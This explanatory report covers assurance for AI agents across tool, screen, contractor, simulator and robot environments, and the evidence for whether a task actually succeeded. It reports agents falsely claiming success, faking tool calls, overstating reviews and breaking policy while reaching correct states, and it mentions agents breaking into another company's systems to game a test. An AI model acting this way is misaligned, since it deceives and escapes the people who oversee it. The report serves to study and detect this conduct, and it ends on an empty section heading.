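# Assurance requirements for AI agents across different operating environments

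## Agents, their operating environments and the meaning of assurance

An AI agent is a language model set up so that its outputs change something outside it. For example, the model's text can become a database entry, a click on a web page, a message to another agent or a movement of a robot arm. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a stock database or a laboratory bench. Assurance is justified confidence that the agent will do its task within its limits and fail safely if it fails. This confidence rests on evidence, not on the agent's own claims.

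As of December 2026, agents routinely finish long software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Drawing on METR's November update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks worth about a human work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The headline measure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely be left alone. Agents are also weaker at work that requires judgment than at work that can be checked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff,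 who found none of them useful. Agents can still do a great deal, and the practical question is how much to entrust to them, where, and on what evidence.

### From model to agent

A laboratory manager might, for example, ask an agent to restock a buffer solution (a liquid that holds acidity steady) and prepare a 96-well test plate (a plastic tray of small wells for running many tests at once). The agent checks the remaining stock through the inventory system's API, the set of operations the system offers to other programs. It then orders more buffer on a supplier's website and hires a courier to fetch the bottle. Finally, it rehearses the plate preparation in a simulator before running it on a real liquid-handling robot, which draws up and dispenses set volumes.

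The model on its own can do none of this, because all it does is turn text or images into more text. The harness makes an agent of it by running a loop, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, set out formally. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $e_t$. In the laboratory, the loop begins like this:

1. The harness takes a signal from the environment and packs it, together with the goal and selected history, into a context $c_t$.
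2. The model generates a proposal $y_t$ from that context, here a request to read the stock record for the buffer.
3. The harness checks the proposal and, if it passes, executes an action $a_t$.
4. The environment moves to a new state $e_{t+1}$ and returns a result or an error, which goes into the next context.

The loop then repeats until the model proposes to stop or the harness ends the run.

The model works only from $c_t$, not from $e_t$ itself, so a fact that the harness does not pick up, such as a colleague taking a bottle from the shelf this morning, cannot influence the proposal $y_t$. The proposal is also distinct from the action $a_t$, since one proposal may lead to no action or to several. The harness can refuse a proposal, cap an amount in it or ask a person before acting.

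*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop more finely, into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, but mainly contrasts agents with chatbots. A model that answers a single question has no lasting goal and does not act on anything outside the conversation. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document, a chatbot that follows it may write something misleading, while an agent may run code or send out private data.

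### Why a result belongs to the whole system

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to the end of August 2026, write the thing that produces a result as

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment and $U$ the delegator, meaning the person or institution that sets the goal and grants the authority to pursue it. In the example, $U$ is the manager. A technician who watches the robot and can halt it is an operator, and need not be the delegator. The courier and the colleagues who share the bench have neither role. They bear consequences of a system that they never set in motion, so Zhu and Cai place them outside $S$, with their own claim to notice and redress.

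The harness can change a score by tens of percentage points. Zhang and colleagues ran Kimi K2.7, a model from the company Moonshot AI, on the same 45 coding tasks in four harnesses, four times each. It averaged 48.89% in OpenCode and 10.56% in Codex CLI. On a set of long planning tasks, it did better in Codex CLI (54%) than in OpenCode (27.67%). The ranking of models also depended on the harness. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI but lost to it by about 30 points in OpenCode. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an older pair of scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on a single coding benchmark, 45.9% and 55.4%, depending on the harness. These gaps between harnesses exceed the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers routinely report as progress in models.

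With newer models, average scores differ less between harnesses. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks in November. The harness averages all lay between 42.9% and 45.2%, and the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores. But the models' scores ranged so widely, from 18.8% to 62.5%, that they hid other effects. Among the five best models, the harness's share of the variation rose from 0.36% to 16.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 53.2% of attempts in Claude Code and 64.7% in Hermes, a difference three times the gap between the first and fourth models overall.

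Agents with similar average success rates can also succeed on different tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares two harnesses for the same Qwen model on 570 cases. The model succeeded on 75 cases only in the first harness and on 59 only in the second. The totals differ by 16 cases, less than 3% of the set, but the outcomes differed in nearly a quarter of cases. A manager who wants one particular plate prepared has reason to consider these case-level differences as well as the totals.

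By contrast, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that the harness had a smaller effect. On long AI research tasks, three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings, and no model's best score out of three runs moved by more than 0.035. Average scores moved by up to 0.055, so the harness mostly affected consistency in this study. That still matters to a delegator, who usually gets one run rather than the best of three. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that institutions buying agents test the model and the harness as a pair.

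Two examples are enough to justify including $E$ and $U$, without a benchmark. A successful purchase on a replica of a shop, which testers can restore after every run, is weak evidence that the agent will succeed in a live shop with changing terms and a real card. And if the manager authorised purchases up to €200, an order for €300 is a failure, even if the model and harness are unchanged and the same bottle arrives in the refrigerator.

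### Competence, action coverage and assurance

Zhu and Cai distinguish three ways an agent can improve. Policy competence improves when the model picks better actions, or recovers from more kinds of error, through an unchanged interface. Action coverage improves when the harness exposes more tools, applications, agents or devices. Assurance improves when authorisation, checking, containment and recovery become more reliable. In the laboratory, a newer model that no longer mixes up two units of concentration is more competent. Connecting the robot to an agent that could previously only order supplies widens that agent's action coverage. A balance that independently confirms how much liquid went into the plate adds assurance without changing the agent's competence.

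Product announcements tend not to distinguish an agent's competence from whether it stays within its permissions. OpenAI reports a gain in competence on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. It also updated the Codex harness alongside the model and reports a 1.9-fold speed-up from both changes combined. Neither result measures whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

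An agent can complete a task correctly and still act unsafely, so competence alone does not provide assurance. Koc and colleagues graded attempts for both correctness and safety. In one of their tasks, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but disclosing that entry in the reply breaks a safety rule. Across the benchmark, 26,151 attempts met every correctness criterion, and 2,589 of them (9.9%) failed on safety. Some of these failures are probably artefacts of the grading. The grader was itself a model, human annotators upheld only 10 of the 17 safety failures they rechecked, and several criteria fail an answer merely for omitting something. Even so, models rank differently on skill and safety. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of runs, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 9.4%.

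Zhu and Cai think that coverage has advanced faster than assurance. In the work they reviewed, researchers and companies provide more convincing documentation of new ways for agents to act than of checking, recovery or control. Their judgment concerns selected studies, and they do not measure the whole field.

Engineers have long used "assurance" in a stricter sense. A vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same wording. A claim in this sense is a true-or-false statement that limits the value of some property, and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The agent is trustworthy" is therefore too vague to be a claim, unlike "For the next thirty days,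 with the current supplier catalogue, fewer than one order in a thousand will exceed the manager's spending limit." Assurance applies to a particular claim about a particular system, and an assurance case is the structured argument that connects the claim to its evidence.

### Five environments and what separates them

The five steps of the laboratory job fall into the five kinds of environment that Zhu and Cai compare: software tools, a live computer screen, other agents or hired people, a simulated world, and a robot or laboratory instrument. Their review gives real examples of each. Agents change airline bookings through database calls. They operate ordinary desktop programs by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. On one online marketplace, an agent can post a paid errand, accept an applicant, check the evidence that the errand was completed and release payment.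 Voyager, a research agent, explores the game Minecraft by writing code and keeping what works. Coscientist, an agent built on GPT-4, optimised chemical reactions using automated laboratory equipment.

These environments differ in three properties. The first is delegated authority, which covers what changes the agent may start and whose approval it needs. An agent with little authority only recommends a supplier, one with more fills a basket for the manager to approve, and one with the most makes the payment.

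Temporal persistence concerns how long a task lasts and what remains after it ends. Zhu and Cai insist on separating memory from permission. An agent that remembers last month's supplier prices is convenient, but a payment card that still works after the job has ended is a continuing risk, because policies change and so do the people a purchase affects.

Environmental coupling is how directly an agent's actions affect things that nobody can restore to their exact starting condition after a trial. Testers can reset a simulated plate at will and can sometimes cancel an order, but they cannot return a dispensed reagent to its bottle uncontaminated.

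The properties vary independently. For example, an agent can run in a simulation for weeks with full authority and harm nothing, while a single API call that takes milliseconds can pay an invoice.

The names of the environments are less informative than they seem, because they overlap. "Software tool" and "screen" name the channel through which an agent acts, while "hired people", "simulated world" and "robot" name what the agent reaches through a channel. A short API call may affect a live bank, as Zhu and Cai point out, while a generated landscape that looks endless may run inside a simulator that resets in a moment. Software calls can also control laboratory instruments, in some cases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Sorting actions by channel alone would put the stock lookup and the robot run in the same class, although the lookup changes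 nothing and the robot uses up the buffer. An assessment therefore has to start from the three properties of the particular action. Zhu and Cai also argue that the amount of evidence should increase with persistence and coupling.

### Four questions for each environment

For every environment Zhu and Cai ask what shows success, what stays hidden, which controls apply and what remains uncheckable with those controls in place. For the laboratory job the answers look roughly like this:

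| Step | What shows success | What stays hidden | Which controls apply | What stays uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock lookup through the inventory API | A returned record for the right item | Rules and effects outside the call's declared form | A fixed list of operations; checks on each argument | Whether this is the buffer the manager meant |
| Order on the supplier's website | An order record and receipt, found by a separate query | Pop-ups, changed terms, other users' edits, planted instructions | A login and card with narrow limits; confirmation before payment | Effects on the account or on other people that nobody thought to look for |
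| Delivery by a hired courier | A signed delivery record and an acceptance decision | How the courier handled the bottle; the courier's competence and incentives | Proof of identity, a written brief, a budget, a way to settle disputes | Whether the record is truthful |
| Simulated dry run | The recorded state of the simulated plate, over repeated runs | Mismatches between the simulator and the real robot | Runs under altered conditions; comparison with the real machine | Whether the agent learned the task or a quirk of the simulator |
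| Run on the real robot | Independent measurement of the dispensed volumes | Wear, contamination, a partly blocked tip | Interlocks, staged trials, an emergency stop, a responsible expert | Whether damage stays limited when the model or the instrument is wrong |

An interlock is a device or rule outside the model that makes a dangerous action impossible while some condition holds. For example, a switch can cut power to a robot arm while its enclosure door is open. An interlock works regardless of the model's output, unlike a written instruction to be careful.

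Every step can pass its own check while the job as a whole fails. Suppose the agent misreads the request and looks up a buffer of the wrong acidity. The inventory returns an accurate figure for that buffer, the supplier's receipt matches the order, the courier delivers the right box, the simulated run finishes without errors and the robot dispenses exact volumes, but the plate is useless. The same can happen with permissions, where a series of individually permitted calls produces an outcome that nobody would have permitted. Zhu and Cai class such failures as problems of composition, which checks on the form of each call do not address.

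## Evidence that a task succeeded

Evidence of success is any observation that is more probable if the agent did the task than if it did not. Suppose an agent writes "order placed" after every attempt, including those in which the payment failed. The manager learns nothing from the message, because it would have arrived either way. The strength of an observation $o$ is the ratio

$$\frac{P(o \mid \text{task done})}{P(o \mid \text{task not done})},$$

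and a ratio of 1 makes the observation worthless.

An observation is weaker evidence of success when the agent can produce it without doing the work, so it matters that evidence is independent of the agent. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence other than the model's own account can settle whether the work succeeded, whether it followed the rules and whether it had important side effects.

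### Six kinds of evidence

Ordered from the least to the most independent of the agent, the evidence for the laboratory job could be:

1. The agent's own statement, such as "the plate is ready".
2. The action log, which is the harness's record of each call and each returned result.
3. Another model's judgment, based on the log, the statement or screenshots.
4. A state predicate, which is a yes-or-no test run on the environment itself, such as whether an order record exists with the right quantity.
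5. A record that another party holds, such as the supplier's invoice or the bank's card statement.
6. An independent physical measurement, such as the weight of the filled plate.

Ranking evidence by its independence from the agent is only approximate. A model judge that reads only the agent's closing message is no more independent than the message, and a log loses its value as evidence if the agent can write to it. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Independent evidence can also be inaccurate. For example, an uncalibrated weighing scale can still give wrong readings even if the agent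 has no control over it.

Environments offer different kinds of evidence that a task succeeded. Software tools are the easiest case, because a call returns structured data that a second program can query again. An agent using a computer screen sees pixels, while many of the facts are in files and databases. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reads those facts through browser debugging protocols, settings databases and saved files, but on a machine the researchers controlled. A laboratory manager cannot query a supplier's database, so the best evidence about a live purchase is usually a record held by the supplier or the bank. Hired people supply records and testimony, which depend on their honesty. A simulator exposes its whole state but contains nothing physical to measure. When a robot fills a well, no database holds the true volume, so someone has to look or measure.

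### False success in customer service and personal apps

False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured it on two tests that use a program to check the environment's final state. In tau2-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telecom company, and the program compares the final state with the one the task specifies. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from the test's public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by their closing messages, using text patterns that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 checked cases.

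| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False successes made up 36% of failures but only about 6% of all runs, since most runs succeeded. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

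Telecom is the only domain in which the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state. A second party who can check may suppress false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because he had only one such domain, with 15 false successes, and telecom differs from the other domains in other ways. For example, troubleshooting a phone may end more often in a transfer to a human, which his patterns classify as honest failure. A fair test would run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

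AppWorld, the other test, gives coding agents tasks in email, payment, shopping and music apps. The agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so its report needs no interpretation. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent wrote "success". These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" on finishing, and also excluded 3,120 runs that ended with no status. The 75.8% therefore applies only to agents that could report failure and did write a status, not to agents in general.

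### Reports of work that nobody did

A state predicate suits tasks that change the environment in a definite way, such as issuing a refund. When a manager asks an agent to review forty files, the final state is a report, and a good report looks much like a bad one. OverclaimBench, a test by Smyth and colleagues, handles this by comparing the report with the action log. Its five tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a review of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into each model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped the review. The researchers count a file as touched if even one line unique to it reached the agent.

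In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file untouched. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, so 80.4% misled the reader. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

False claims of a full review hid real defects. The files contained planted faults, and runs that made these claims missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that reported a gap in their review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

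In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent starts to handle parts of the job. Requiring subagents raised the share of runs that touched every file. Among the reviews that still had gaps, however, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. The rise does not prove that delegation makes an agent less honest, because subagents turned many incomplete reviews into complete ones, and those that remained incomplete may have been harder. Even so, the results show that using subagents is not a substitute for checking the report.

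Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates should not be read as typical of all agent work. But false reports are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

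In a separate set of 339 such claims, which the agents had conceded after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Many of these came with real evidence about the wrong thing. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one in the user's request. Another reported a healthy deployment based on a health check of the previous version. Evidence has to concern the same object, version and time as the claim, so a genuine delivery receipt for last month's buffer would not support a claim about a later delivery.

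Agents' admissions of failure are much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that one model and harness failed. The agent left a final report in 35 cases, and all 35 reports said it had verified every requirement.

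It is less certain why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish a task, because graders often cannot distinguish a finished task from a convincing account of one. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

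### Robots and visible failures

Camera images of its own work might help a coding agent that operates a robot make fewer false claims of success. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 30 manipulation tasks, such as standing up dominoes, solving the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card. The agents controlled the robots through 13 interfaces, ranging from joint angles to ready-made skills such as "pick". Reaching the goal did not end an episode, so the agent had to decide when it had finished. An independent scorer judged the physical outcome without telling the agent the verdict.

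In simulation, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed episodes and 70.9% of Codex's ended in a claim of completion. In the same paper, Claude Code claimed completion in 94.6% of episodes, and 26.0% of those claims were false. These figures imply that about 70% of episodes succeeded and that nearly all of these ended in a claim. A claim of completion therefore raises the probability of success from about 70% to 74%, a strength ratio of roughly 1.2. For Codex, it raises the probability from about 72% to 78%. An episode without a claim had almost certainly failed.

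The failures were often visible in frames the agent had already received. When the researchers gave the last of these frames to a fresh model, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same underlying model as the agent, so an inability to see the failures cannot fully explain its false claims. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

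Checking each movement did little to reduce false claims of completion. When Bai and colleagues added automatic checks on grasping and placing, the share of failed episodes with a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. When the system also retried failed movements, the share fell to 75.0%, but task success did not improve. These comparisons rest on 60 episodes each, so the percentages are imprecise. The effect was weak because a robot can place three dominoes securely and still space them too far apart to topple one another.

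An agent's claim of success is sometimes stronger evidence than this. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another test of agents that write code to control robots, the three configurations wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts. They correctly claimed it in 88% to 98% of successful ones, which gives strength ratios between about 3 and 6.5. The agents and tasks differ too much between tests to say why these claims were stronger evidence. A delegator would have to measure the ratio for the particular agent and kind of task before giving its claims any weight.

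### Models as judges

Reading every log is slow, so many developers use another model to judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best combination reached 0.64, and giving judges the full task specification did not help. On AppWorld the best result was 0.54. The judges treated confident wording as a sign of completion, but such wording is common in false successes.

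A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to 0.67–0.70 when it was transferred between the airline and retail domains. The classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should review first, but it cannot confirm that a particular refund exists.

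Newer evidence is more favorable to model judges. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the tool records that preceded it, guided by a list of common kinds of false claim. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given the same records and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The detector used a much newer model than Advani's judges and had a narrower task, since it checked claims one at a time instead of judging a whole run. I think the two results are compatible, and they suggest that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which things it has to compare.

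Judges can also be too strict. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of whether agents comply with policies, a model judge reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while human annotators found them in 20%. Only 38 of the judge's 159 reports were correct. Judging how an agent worked seems harder than judging what it achieved. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found lower agreement with humans on process than on outcome in all three of its settings.

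NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes model judges that compare an agent's factual claims with a trusted collection of documents. This method suits a research report with citations, but reference documents cannot establish that an agent completed a physical task, such as moving a bottle of buffer to the refrigerator.

### Writing and auditing state predicates

A state predicate is only as good as the conditions in it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a test that returns 1 only if the new state fully and correctly reflects every expected effect of an action. For an order of two bottles with a limit of €200, the test on the new state $e'$ might be

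$$C(e') = [\text{order exists}] \wedge [\text{item} = \text{requested buffer}] \wedge [\text{quantity} = 2] \wedge [\text{total} \le 200].$$

A test that checks only whether an order exists would pass an order for one bottle, even if the task required more. A test that also checks the order's details can wrongly fail a correct order if it runs before the supplier's system has updated. The call that placed the order does not determine what to check or when, so someone who knows the task has to write those conditions.

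Agents leave tasks partly complete often enough that the unmet conditions matter. Wei and colleagues wrote an average of 6.9 checks for each of 1,000 desktop tasks. GPT-5.4 passed an average of 88.4% of the checks per task but fully completed only 68.3% of tasks. The programmed checks matched human verdicts more closely than a model judge did, especially where success depended on details that screenshots do not show.

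An agent that sets its own success conditions can choose ones it has already met. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), a system that turns laboratory protocols into simulated robot tasks, uses one model to write the program that carries out the protocol and another to derive the success conditions from the protocol without seeing the program. Both models can still misread the protocol in the same way.

Automated success checks can also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the checker had rejected an acceptable result, and in 7 the task itself was broken. One broken task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate varied with the kind of check. None of the 24 verdicts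 on WorkArena, which checks named fields in business records, were wrong, compared with 17.5% on OSWorld, where a desktop task may have several valid solutions. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it does not estimate how often these benchmarks pass bad work.

### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

An agent can also leave exactly the right state behind and still have acted wrongly. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A run kept its success only if it also met six conditions:

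- The agent's actions followed company policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported data accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of the extra conditions. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's fell from 68% to 16%. Mistral had outscored Kimi on these tasks before the conditions were added, but scored below it afterwards.

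A state predicate checks only the final state, so it can miss violations of rules about how an agent acts. Suppose a manager requires approval before any payment. An agent that asks for approval and one that skips it leave identical order records, so any test on those records gives the same result for both. Unauthorized reading is even harder to detect, because opening a confidential price list changes nothing in the environment. Checking rules about conduct requires a test on the whole sequence of states and actions. That test relies on the action log, so it matters who can alter the log.

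The 27–78% range combines violations of very different severity. Misquoting a baggage rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a graded penalty would be a natural improvement. Of the violations they analysed in Kimi's airline runs, 47.8% misstated policy and 30.4% breached it. GPT-5 judged the runs. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model tested, but this check does not show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The tested models are more than a year old, but the test's blind spot does not depend on the model.

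### A valid measurement and a wrong conclusion

Physical measurement is the most independent evidence on the list, but someone still has to interpret it. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders and identifies them by X-ray diffraction. This technique uses the angles and strengths of scattered X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged. In November 2023, A-Lab's team reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts (71%) over 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

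*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that two thirds of A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known materials. A-Lab had predicted compounds in which each element occupies its own fixed positions. In the known versions, different elements share positions at random, and the two arrangements can produce similar diffraction patterns. The instrument had measured real powders, but the critics objected to what the automated analysis concluded from the patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab group, conceded that a human could analyse these samples better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

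In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, in which they reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, many more than the critics had accepted. Diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They removed one further compound because the training data had mistakenly included it. They also gave up the interpretation that had made the result famous, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

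The original conclusion required inferring an atomic structure from a diffraction pattern, identifying that structure as the intended compound, and judging the compound to be a discovery. A good diffractometer ensures only that the pattern is reliable. Measuring the powder cannot show whether the compound is new, because that depends on what other chemists have already made.

### Checks for the laboratory job

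For the buffer and the plate, a cheap check exists at each step:

| Step | Plausible false claim | Cheapest check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock lookup | "One bottle left", although the query failed and the agent reused last week's figure | A separate script repeats the query and compares item number and count |
| Order | "Two bottles ordered", although the basket never got past payment | The manager looks for a matching item, quantity and total in the supplier's order history |
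| Delivery | "Delivered to the laboratory", although the courier left the box in another building | A colleague scans the bottle's barcode at the refrigerator |
| Simulated dry run | "All 96 wells filled", although the run stopped after row F | A script counts the wells at target volume in the simulator's saved state |
| Robot run | "Plate prepared", although a blocked tip left one column empty | A technician weighs the plate before and after |

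The last check, weighing the plate, works because the error is large. At 100 microlitres per well, filling the plate adds about 9.6 grams, and missing a column of eight wells leaves it 0.8 grams short. Weighing would not catch a robot that put too much into one well and too little into the next, or one that dispensed water instead of buffer. Detecting those errors requires measuring individual wells, which costs more.

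A plate could pass all of these checks and still be useless, as with the buffer of the wrong acidity. If the manager asked only for "buffer", whoever wrote the checks had nothing more exact to work from. Cao and colleagues note a similar limit in their method, which cannot detect violations of expert norms that nobody has written down. State checks can establish that the result matches the specification, but the manager, or someone who knows what the plate is for, has to judge whether the specification describes what the manager wanted.

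## Hidden state: what the agent and its checkers cannot see

Every check on the laboratory job relies on what a person, program or instrument can observe. Hidden state is any fact that affects the outcome but does not appear in those observations. An agent that lacks such a fact can cause harm while following its instructions, and a checker that lacks it can approve the result.

### Partial observability

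Decision theorists call an environment partially observable if an agent's observations do not fully identify its state. After an action $a$, the agent receives an observation $o$, which depends on the environment's state $e$ but may fit several states. The agent therefore needs a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each action and observation, the belief should change as follows:

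$$b_{t+1}(e') \propto P(o \mid e', a) \sum_{e} P(e' \mid e, a)\, b_t(e)$$

The sum is the probability that the action led to the new state $e'$, given what the agent believed before. The agent multiplies this probability by the probability of observing $o$ in that state, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent presses "Pay" on the supplier's website and the page goes blank. In past cases like this, 80% of payments went through. The agent opens the order history and finds no new order. If one in ten new orders takes a few minutes to appear there, the probability that the payment went through falls from 80% to about 29%. An agent that assumes the payment failed and pays again will buy the buffer twice in more than a quarter of such cases.

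A fact is completely hidden from an observer if each observation is as probable when the fact is true as when it is false. The observer then needs a different kind of observation to learn the fact, because better reasoning cannot recover it. A language model generates text from its context rather than calculating these probabilities, so its statements about the environment can change in ways the observations do not justify.

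### Hidden from the agent, the checker or both

The remedy depends on whether the agent or its checkers lack the information. If a screenshot does not show the agent that a form failed to save, the harness can run a test program to read the saved file and pass the result to the agent before its next action.

The agent can also see something that its checkers cannot. Suppose the agent closes a pop-up that announces new return terms. The order record looks the same whether or not the pop-up appeared, so the manager cannot use it to find out. The manager needs a recording of everything the agent received, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

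Neither remedy helps when a pipette tip is partly blocked and no camera can see the blockage. If a fact is hidden from both the agent and the checker, someone has to add a new observation, such as weighing the plate. If that is impractical, the delegator can only limit the damage the hidden fact could do.

### What each environment hides

A software tool returns only the fields its designers chose to include. An inventory record may show two bottles in stock without showing that another group has reserved both. Zhu and Cai point out that a technically successful call can still break an institution's policy or go against a preference the user never stated. Even a call that only reads data can have an undeclared effect, because it may bring confidential information into the model's context.

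On a live screen, what a click does depends on things a screenshot may not show. Typed text goes to whichever window has focus, and a notification can cover a button just before the agent clicks it. Other people may be changing the same document or shopping basket from their own computers. A page can also contain prompt injection, which is text that redirects an agent reading it.

With a contractor, the hidden facts include the contractor's own actions, a problem economists call hidden action. The manager can see that a bottle was delivered, but not whether it spent the afternoon in a hot van. The same problem arises with software contractors. Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, treats the remote agent's internal workings as hidden. Zhu and Cai stress that a "completed" status does not establish that the delegator got the desired result.

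Simulators simplify the environments they represent. If a robot simulator treats every pipette tip as clear, querying its state will never reveal a blockage. Simulators that generate scenes as video may also lose track of objects outside the current view. According to Zhu and Cai, the visual memory of Google DeepMind's Genie 3 extends to about one minute.

A physical robot is subject to everything its simulator left out. Its seals wear, a used pipette tip can contaminate a clean well, and its own arm can block the camera. A person may be standing just outside the camera's view.

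### Changes between check and action

A fact that the agent has checked can change before the agent acts on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If changes occur at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one change during a delay $\Delta$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda\Delta}$. If a price changes once every ten days on average, the probability that it changes during a five-minute delay is about 0.03%. The probability rises to about 6% if the agent prepares the basket in the afternoon and the manager approves it 16 hours later.

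Checking again just before acting shortens the delay between the check and the action but does not remove it. A better solution is to make the condition part of the action, so that the supplier's system accepts the order only if the total is at most €200 at that moment. Many websites do not offer this option. For a robot, even a fraction of a second matters, because a hand can enter the workspace after the camera takes its picture. An interlock on the enclosure door avoids this problem by monitoring the door continuously.

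### The Singapore and Korea test

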